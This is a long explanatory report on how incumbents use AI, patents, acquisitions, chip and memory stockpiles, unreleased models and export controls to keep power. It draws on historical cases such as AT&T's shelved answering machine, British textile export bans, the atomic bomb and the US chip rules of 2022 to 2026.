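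The record is more mixed than some people who use the analogy suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. For Oman, this claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

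Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will show in governments relying less on income taxes and more on taxes from AI companies. Their own figures give reason to doubt this warning sign. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, yet Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

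The oil states therefore suggest that a government with independent income can choose whether to treat people well, and that earlier institutions and the fear of revolt influence the choice. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also note that oil runs out and needs people to extract it, whereas AI keeps improving and would eventually need almost nobody. Both differences suggest the curse would be stronger for AI, at least in countries that are autocratic when it arrives.

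### How an AI industry might turn wealth into power

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes what is explicitly a worst case. The most advanced AI remains so expensive that only a few companies can build it. The American government, anxious about China, exempts them from rules on land, energy and data. It then finances them, limits competition among them and guards their secrets, until the boundary between the industry and the security services disappears. Cheap capital and light regulation let the companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and business software, which extends the exemptions to more of the economy. Because every other firm needs AI, the industry could punish a critic by withholding its best models or quietly supplying worse ones.

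No one in this scenario has to plan the outcome, because each exemption is a response to a real shortage or rival. For the same reason, incumbents outside the industry might not object until late.

Carvalho's second mechanism can operate even if AI is cheap. European elites extended the vote and built welfare states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes endangered them and stopped production. If machines both do the work and watch the streets, elites lose that reason for making concessions, however many companies supply the machines.

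### What happens to incumbents who refuse

Kulveit and colleagues, who are less concerned with which people gain power, argue that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well because they need human participation. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. As AI takes over more of the work, firms and states will come under pressure to hand over decisions too, because those that hold back eventually lose out to those that don't. A company that insists on human approval pays more and decides more slowly than its competitors, so it loses customers and investors. A state that insists on human officers may lose a war.

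On this account, refusing to automate is a poor strategy even for the powerful. Capturing the gains from AI is also risky, because an owner who delegates every decision still owns the business but may no longer understand what it does. The owner might be very rich yet have less and less influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They also doubt that governments can solve this by sharing out the proceeds, since people who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer needs them.

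This argument depends mainly on competition, so it applies least where competition is weak. A profession with a legal monopoly can refuse AI for as long as the law protects it, and two rival states could agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how long the displacement would take, and the railway cases showed that a refusal can last for decades before it fails.

People would also keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, observes that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections might continue while officials relied on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws. The disagreement is over whether voters could still constrain a government that no longer needed their taxes, labour or military service. No country has yet been in that position. The democratic oil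 producers come closest, and their voters have kept their power.

### Replies to the entrenchment argument

In his reply to Laine, Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt and calls government action "pretty likely". He argues that governments will have many chances to regulate AI before it becomes too powerful for them to control. If several AI companies limit each other's power, no one group may be strong enough to overthrow the state. Voters who now tolerate large fortunes because they think capitalism needs them may be less willing to tolerate immortal plutocrats who do no work.

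A wealth tax would then undo Laine's frozen distribution. If the economy and all fortunes grew by 30 per cent a year, and a tax reduced the growth of large fortunes to 20 per cent, their share of the economy would halve in about nine years, even as their owners became richer. The weakness of the reply is that wealth taxes have powerful supporters today and still fail. Alexander expects them to keep failing in the United States for some years, and says the useful task is to keep government democratic.

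Several of Alexander's other reasons concern comfort more than power. Large families might divide fortunes, settlers might leave for other stars, and goods might become so plentiful that money bought little of interest. In a follow-up from early 2026, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for all, but doesn't calculate how small it is. Alexander argues that even under oligarchs, people would live well on charity, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. But people who live on gifts can be comfortable and still have no say in anything, which was Laine's complaint.

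### Would capital protect today's elites?

The owners might be mistaken about their prospects. European landowners entered the industrial revolution with much of the capital and most of the political power. Over the next century or two they lost their dominance, largely because the fastest growth came in factories and railways that other people built. Owning land protected their wealth far better than their power, and many of their descendants are still rich.

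This can happen even if newcomers take only a small share of growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, today's owners capture 90 per cent of the growth on their own wealth and newcomers take the rest. After ten doublings the owners would be about 600 times richer, but their share of all wealth would have fallen to 60 per cent. After fourteen they would hold less than half. Fourteen doublings would take more than three centuries at 3 per cent growth a year, but only fourteen years if AI made the economy double every year.

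A propertied class can also defeat the people below it and then lose power to those it hires for protection. Roman senators gradually reduced many small farmers to dependence, and relied on professional and later foreign soldiers for defence. By the eighth century, military and church leaders had replaced the senators as rulers of most of the former western empire. Investors may be in a similar position if their wealth depends on a few AI companies and on a state willing to enforce contracts against those companies.

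*on owning galaxies* argues against the belief that shares in OpenAI will buy moons and galaxies, and attributes that belief to "a huge lack of imagination". A share is valuable only while somebody will enforce the owner's rights, and whoever controls much stronger AI might see no reason to do so. But the end of property rights would not necessarily help people who own little, because the strongest would take what they wanted from them too.

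These doubts about the owners' future do not make them likely to resist AI. Incumbents act on what they expect, and each owner can expect to do better by investing in AI than by staying out. So an elite can promote its own replacement for decades while every member profits.

### The premises that decide the matter

How completely machines replace labour matters most for people who work for a living. If an important part of the work still needs humans, workers can strike, professions can bargain, and states have a reason to run schools. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* doubts that present methods will become reliable enough for full replacement. For work done at a computer, the trend counts against that doubt. In 2025 Drago and Laine cited a finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, though they thought robots were further off.

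In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Drago and Laine draw on this work, as do Kulveit and colleagues. If wages followed this path, workers would have the least reason to resist automation while they still had the power to do so.

Property rights mainly determine which of today's owners keep their power. The collapse of those rights would ruin many shareholders but would not give a clerk displaced by automation any more leverage.

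The remaining premise is that capability stays concentrated. Drago and Laine recount an example from the study of states and technology. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power and wealth more evenly. Carvalho treated the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that AI might be more like iron, which would leave the leading companies with much less power over their customers and foreign governments. According to *How to Count AIs*, where the gains go is a hard economic question because it depends on how buyers and sellers in many markets respond to prices.

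Even if concentration lasts, a claim of permanent disempowerment also has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Laine's essay and *The Intelligence Curse* give a plausible reason, the loss of people's bargaining power, but the oil democracies show that democracy can survive the loss of one kind of bargaining power.

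While only incumbents can afford the strongest AI systems, they gain from using them and have little need for laws to keep others out. If AI becomes cheap enough for a small firm, a poor country or a group of dissidents to run something nearly as good, incumbents have rivals to fear, and restricting access starts to be worth the drawbacks.

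## How does stockpiling a technology protect an incumbent?

A stockpile protects an incumbent only while rivals have no other way to get what is in it. An incumbent can stockpile rights such as patents, firms that might have grown into rivals, physical inputs such as computer chips, or finished capabilities that it keeps unreleased, such as an AI model or the knowledge of a flaw in widely used software. Some of these last much longer than others. A patent can keep competitors away for up to twenty years, while an AI capability that is already on sale may lose half its value in about three months.

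### Buying a patent and shelving it

Arrow's replacement effect assumes that no rival can enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked how much the monopolist would pay for a patent that would otherwise let a rival enter.

Suppose a patent on a substitute for a monopolist's product is up for auction. If the monopolist wins, it earns £100 million over the life of the patent. If a newcomer wins, the two firms compete, prices fall, and each earns £40 million. The newcomer will therefore pay up to £40 million for the patent, while the monopolist will pay up to £60 million, the difference between its earnings in the two cases. The monopolist wins with a bid just above £40 million. Economists call this pre-emptive patenting.

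The monopolist can outbid the newcomer for the patent because competition would shrink the two firms' total profit from 100 to 80. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but they don't take part in the bidding. The monopolist need not use the patent once it has bought it. If a factory for the substitute would cost £10 million and bring in only £5 million more, the monopolist is better off not building it, and owning the patent still keeps the newcomer out.

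Even a monopolist that is inefficient at research has reason to outspend more efficient rivals, according to the thesis Salant (1982) summarised in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*.

But the strategy fails if there are several ways into the market. If there are two equally good patents, and a newcomer is willing to pay £40 million for each, the monopolist would have to spend over £80 million to buy both and defend a monopoly worth only £60 million to it. Research is also less predictable than an auction, and the replacement effect gives the monopolist less reason than a challenger to hurry. When the timing of success is uncertain and the invention is large enough, the monopolist may therefore invest less than the challenger and win the patent less than half the time. It may do better to wait and buy whatever the challenger invents.

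### AT&T and the answering machine

AT&T, which held a monopoly over most American telephone service, shelved one of its own inventions. In early 1935, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at the company's research laboratories, had a machine in his office that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape, according to *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation* in Communications of the ACM. AT&T soon ordered the laboratories to stop work on magnetic tape. Hardly anyone knew of Hickman's research until the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found his notebook in the company's archives.

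Clark also found memoranda that explained the decision. Managers thought people would use the telephone much less if they knew someone might be recording them. They thought businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. AT&T also believed that a large share of calls, about two thirds by one estimate, were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious, and that the people making them would stop using the telephone.

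Accounts of the case differ on how much AT&T suppressed. The essay in Communications of the ACM presents Hickman's tape as new to the world. But according to Mechanical Music Digest, the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated a magnetic answering machine in Paris in 1900, and a German company was selling a wire recorder for telephone messages by 1925. Hickman recalled, in a 1978 letter that Brady (1999) published in *Clarence Hickman #2*, that the laboratories began by giving him somebody else's machine. Clark, quoted in Gizmodo, wrote that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged its development, which is also a narrower claim than a ban on all research.

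Recording History's *AT&T's Response* stresses a slightly less sinister motive, the executives' fear that callers would lose their sense of privacy. Both motives were probably real, because callers who felt overheard would have made fewer calls.

Secrecy can explain only the early part of the nearly fifty-year delay often described in this case. Americans did not buy answering machines in large numbers until the 1980s, but German tape technology reached the United States after the Second World War, roughly a decade after Hickman's demonstration. From then on, AT&T's rule against connecting other companies' equipment to its network, described in Smithsonian Magazine, probably mattered more than the research it had kept secret. The machines were also rare in most other countries, where AT&T did not run the telephones, so some of the delay must have had other causes.

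AT&T also seems to have misjudged the threat from recording. People kept making phone calls after recording became common, and an answering machine would have turned some unanswered calls into paid ones.

### Buying the rival

Tim Wu, the legal scholar who made the AT&T story widely known, describes a broader pattern in *The Master Switch* (2010). He calls a dominant company's attempt to consume its potential successors in their infancy the "Kronos effect", after the Greek myth in which Kronos swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The company may buy, sue or copy the young rival, and sometimes the technology survives inside the dominant company. Wu chose his cases from the history of American communications because they were striking, so they don't show how common the practice is.

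In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) measured one version of this in the drug industry. In a killer acquisition, one firm buys another to end the target's research and prevent future competition. In the example above, the newcomer's owners expect £40 million from competing and the monopolist would lose £60 million, so both sides prefer a sale at £50 million and neither has to threaten the other.

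The paper opens with Questcor, a company with a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. A synthetic competitor, Synacthen, was under development for the US market. Questcor bought the US rights to it in 2013 and did not develop it.

Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects, begun by more than 4,000 companies over about twenty-five years, to find out how often this happens. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of illness by the same mechanism. They compared what happened to projects after overlapping purchases, after other purchases, and when nobody bought the company.

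Projects bought by companies with an overlapping product were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue than those bought by other companies. The two groups had developed at the same rate before the purchase. The difference appeared mainly when the buyer had few competitors or a long time left on its own patent, and so had the most to protect.

Buyers end projects for innocent reasons too, and Cunningham and colleagues tested several:

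- A buyer might take over many projects and keep only the best. But the result also held for companies that had a single drug.
- It might want the scientists. But only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive.
- It might want the underlying chemistry. But the buyers' later drugs showed no sign of it.
- The project might already have been failing. But there was no decline before the sale.

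Unlike other purchases, overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify American competition authorities. This suggests that the buyers were trying to avoid scrutiny.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. Without these acquisitions, the industry would develop over 4 per cent more drug projects. They call the overall effect on society ambiguous, because the hope of a buyout encourages people to start drug companies. That hope also makes the strategy expensive for the incumbent by creating more companies to buy, much as the mill families' £50 offer encouraged the mechanic to build more looms.

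The estimate may not apply to AI. Drug projects leave public records of their trials, so researchers can see when a project stops. A software company that buys a rival can shut down the rival's product or merge it into its own, and outsiders may be unable to tell which happened.

### Who holds the chips and the memory

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known model developers, rented nearly all the chips they used. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in December 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

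AI companies have also tied up a large share of the world's memory chips. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the chips computers use for working memory and storage. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028. Buyers of cheap phones are among those who go without, as IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

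Large orders alone do not show hoarding, because the buyer may need everything it orders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A company growing that fast could order four times what it now uses and run short within a year. OpenAI also appears to use the compute it has. In 2025, about half went to research and training, and the rest ran its products for roughly a billion people.

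The big cloud companies have mostly chosen to rent out their chips rather than hoard them, often to firms that compete with their own AI products. SpaceX, whose AI division develops its own frontier models, also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Hoarding would mean leaving spare chips idle or refusing to let rivals have them at the market price. Owning the chips still gives these companies influence over prices and terms, and they can decline to renew leases.

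The most suspicious-looking case is OpenAI's pair of deals with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025. The deals were only letters of intent, which did not oblige anyone to deliver or accept chips, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the amount at up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40 per cent of world output, in an industry where three companies make over 90 per cent of the supply. That figure was what OpenAI's project might need by 2029, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

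A letter of intent cannot keep chips from other buyers, but it can frighten them into ordering early, and DRAM contract prices did surge after OpenAI's letters. If OpenAI had wanted to raise memory prices for its rivals, the letters would have been a cheap way to do it, but they would also have raised prices for OpenAI, which had not yet secured its own supply.

Binding contracts have since become more important. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung was moving 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Sellers want these contracts as much as buyers do, because memory makers have often built factories during a shortage and then faced a glut. Heavy demand explains the shortage better than hoarding does, but a start-up that cannot get memory until 2028 faces the same delay whatever the cause.

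### Unreleased models and secret flaws

AI companies have working models that the public cannot use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

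Outsiders know that unreleased models exist and that some can produce original mathematics. They do not know how much better these models are than the ones on sale, or how long each company has had them. Some delay is unavoidable, since a responsible company tests a model before selling it. During that delay, the company's own staff can use a model that its competitors cannot. A company might wait six months to gain an advantage or to test safety thoroughly, and outsiders could not tell which from the delay alone. The same is true when a company releases a model only to chosen partners.

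Governments have long stockpiled secret knowledge. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The US National Security Agency kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for several years. Someone then stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a repair the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, malicious software called WannaCry used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including those of many English hospitals.

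The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how soon someone else would find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws and the tools built to exploit them. They estimated that outsiders discover only about 6 per cent of a stockpile each year, and that a typical secret lasts nearly seven years. This supports keeping flaws secret, but the figures date from when people did the searching. AI that can find flaws quickly should shorten the life of every such stockpile.

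The cryptographic weaknesses are a harder case, because the flaws lie in the mathematics. No manufacturer can repair them, so everyone who uses the affected systems has to move to different ones. The two companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had a strong security reason for this, because a published method would have let criminals and foreign governments attack banks, hospitals and ministries before those institutions had time to change their systems.

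Secrecy also benefits the companies. They know which systems are weak, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to safe standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards make misuse harder, but they may also leave outside cryptographers with weaker tools for checking the companies' claims. The government also needs advice from a company that holds such a secret, which gives the company influence that its competitors cannot buy.

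Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the method but announced the danger and how to escape it. This still differs from plain hoarding, because an owner who wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have told nobody. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. The warning was clumsy, however. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week in which cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was and the price of bitcoin plunged.

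The secret will probably not last long anyway. Both companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they also cite in their statement the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Once most of the world has moved to the new standards, the method will be worth little except for reading old messages that somebody copied and saved.

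### How quickly a stockpile loses its value

The price of AI capability already on sale is falling extremely fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

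A 13-fold fall in cost over a year is about 3.7 halvings, because 2 to the power of 3.7 is about 13. That is one halving every 3.2 months. If a company holds a capability that would cost a rival £1 million to match today, matching it would cost about £77,000 after a year and about £6,000 after two.

How fast AI prices fall depends heavily on how they are measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices for AI services and found that, adjusted for each model's quality, they roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task did not fall, because newer models produce longer reasoning and so use more computing for each answer. The table converts these findings into halving times.

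| What the figure measures | Source | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Roodman and Bye | About 3 months |
| The same, when a score is newly reached | Roodman and Bye | About 2 months |
| The same, two years later | Roodman and Bye | About 5 months |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | Zhu | About 11 months |
| Posted price of the same model | Zhu | About 7 years |
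| Price of a completed task | Zhu | No fall |

A rival who wants to match a particular capability will look for the cheapest way to do it, so Epoch AI's figure comes closest to measuring the threat to a stockpiler. It probably overstates that threat somewhat, since a model can equal another's test score and still be less useful at work. Zhu's figures also depend on which tests are included. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training changed the yearly fall by two thirds.

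Neither set of prices covers a capability that only one company has and does not sell. Its value can hold until a rival catches up, and then it may collapse. Rivals usually catch up soon. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

Chips keep their value longer than models do. According to Roodman and Bye, AI has been getting cheaper about six times as fast as compute, which implies that compute halves in price roughly every twenty months. Stored memory can even gain value in a shortage, and better software lets the same chip do more each year. An incumbent that wants a lasting advantage therefore has more reason to hoard chips than to hoard a finished model.

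An incumbent can also keep renewing its lead. A company that stays six months ahead always has something its rivals lack, even though they can buy what it had six months ago for little more than a quarter of the price. But it has to keep paying for research, and one failed project could end its lead. It is safer to use the lead to acquire a longer-lasting advantage, such as a patent, a promising rival or a five-year contract for computer memory.

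## How well can a country keep a technology from its rivals?

A government can forbid everyone in the country to pass a technology on, whereas a company can withhold only what it owns. Governments usually do this through an export control, a law that bans the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, or requires a licence for it. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home in the eighteenth century, and the United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself after 1945. Foreigners had working copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine in about fifteen years and of the American bomb in four. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has obtained a great many of these chips but still cannot make any as good.

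### Britain's artisans and machines

From 1719, British law banned skilled workers in trades such as ironworking from practising them abroad, and anyone who recruited them for a foreign employer risked a fine and prison. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. The law targeted people because they carried the knowledge. According to a book extract from Grove Atlantic, textbooks were unreliable, so foreigners did best to bribe a workman who already knew the process.

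Parliament extended its export bans to more machines as they became more valuable. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes covering cotton and linen tools from 1774, further textile machinery from 1781, and equipment for metalworking, glass, pottery and paper from the mid-1780s. In 1799 Parliament made luring a coal miner abroad as serious an offence as luring a factory worker.

Customs officers had to enforce these restrictions at the ports. Emigrants might have to swear that they were not artisans, but this stopped only artisans who were unwilling to lie. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote in an 1817 letter that American officials asked how he had left without swearing falsely. He answered with a line of satirical verse that blames a false oath on whoever imposes it. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against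 discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of notes on Jeremy's article. Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify offenders. One consul in Philadelphia once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

France systematically recruited English workmen. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts that John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent several decades collecting English industrial secrets for the French government and enticing workmen across the Channel. Much of the transfer to America came through one ambitious young man, Samuel Slater, who had spent more than six years in a Derbyshire cotton mill as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for New York posing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown,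 a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines of Arkwright's type, but nobody there could make them work well enough. Slater rebuilt them largely from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

Arkwright patented his machine in 1769, and a German merchant had copies running near Düsseldorf by about 1784. The bans may have added a few years to these delays, but Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* traces the timing of adoption around Philadelphia partly to market forces and technical constraints. Britain's industrial lead lasted far longer than its monopoly on any machine. Britain was still the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth in the early 1930s, about ninety years after the last ban ended. Cheap coal, experienced workers and nearby suppliers probably did more than the bans to protect that lead.

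The bans cost Britain mainly in lost sales. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep new machines from their foreign competitors, but machine-makers wanted to sell abroad. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, industrialists also objected that the ban encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament let artisans leave freely in 1824 but kept many machines under the ban until 1843. Between those years, a mechanic could legally emigrate to Belgium and build a spinning machine there, but could not legally ship the same machine from Manchester. Jeremy found that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

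### The American bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Information about bombs and their fuel became secret by default, no matter who had discovered it. Passing it to a foreign country could, in the worst cases, bring the death penalty. The Act restricted sharing with allies almost as tightly as with enemies, so Britain lost access even though its scientists had helped build the first bombs.

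The United States also tried stockpiling. From 1944 it joined Britain in buying up uranium ore, mainly from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought that the two countries controlled nearly all the good ore and that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Some of the project's leading scientists expected it to take three to five.

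The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The fuel was a larger obstacle than the design. Soviet troops seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the government then opened or expanded mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had been right that rich ore was scarce, but poorer ore was common, and Stalin was willing to pay whatever it cost to use it.

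By keeping its nuclear work secret, the United States lost Britain's help. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in 1952, and the two governments did not resume full cooperation until 1958. The US government's nuclear monopoly also kept American companies from owning reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

### A treaty with two classes of state

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The American and Soviet governments wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they led the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, a country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections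 of their fissile material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

The indirect routes to a bomb proved hard to close. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Nuclear suppliers responded by agreeing on lists of equipment that they would export only under conditions.

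Indian politicians have called this order "nuclear apartheid". In a 1998 article, written a few months after India's second round of tests, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian government, asked why five countries should be entitled to weapons that they considered too dangerous for everyone else. Much of this complaint's force comes from the cut-off date, because India had not tested a bomb before 1967 and so cannot qualify, however responsibly it behaves. The five have also kept their arsenals for more than half a century after promising to negotiate them away.

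Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that it has kept the number of nuclear states far below what people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. A country without the bomb also gains if its neighbours agree to go without, which may be why nearly every country joined.

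Kennedy's figure is a weak baseline, since he was arguing for arms control and had reason to stress the danger. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. But the treaty made that pressure easier to apply, because inspectors could show that a government was breaking its own promise. The treaty seems to have worked best on countries that could have built a bomb but were undecided.

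### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with uranium, as a physical input through which governments can control a dangerous technology. The researcher Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sees in the American chip rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The rules have changed often, partly because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept making new products that were just weak enough to sell. The sales figures in the table are estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

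| Date | Change in US rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on calculating speed and on the speed of connections between chips | Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China about 240,000 of the resulting A800 and H800 chips in a year |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, which also caught the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 and sold China about 1.5 million by April 2025 |
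| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", with three tiers of country | The new administration dropped it in May 2025, before enforcement |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much stronger H200 | Very few had reached China by July |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries | Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China |

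China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after the American government had allowed their sale, a reversal of the usual roles. In return for allowing sales, America charged a 25 per cent tariff, which it collected by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The rule published in the Federal Register (2026) also capped shipments of each type of chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that when Beijing admitted the first H200s in August 2026, it made ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their allowances outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped, according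 to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

The November rule deals with a gap that had existed from the beginning, when a Chinese company could not buy the best chips but could rent them in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. It exempts systems that recommend products and videos. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. Sellers can supply American companies there without a licence if they report the transactions. The government had already extended the same export law from chips to AI models in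 June 2026, when it ordered one company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models.

### Smuggled, rented and bought early

The controls apply to sales, and an exporter rarely knows where a chip is a year later. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In another case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records, often years later.

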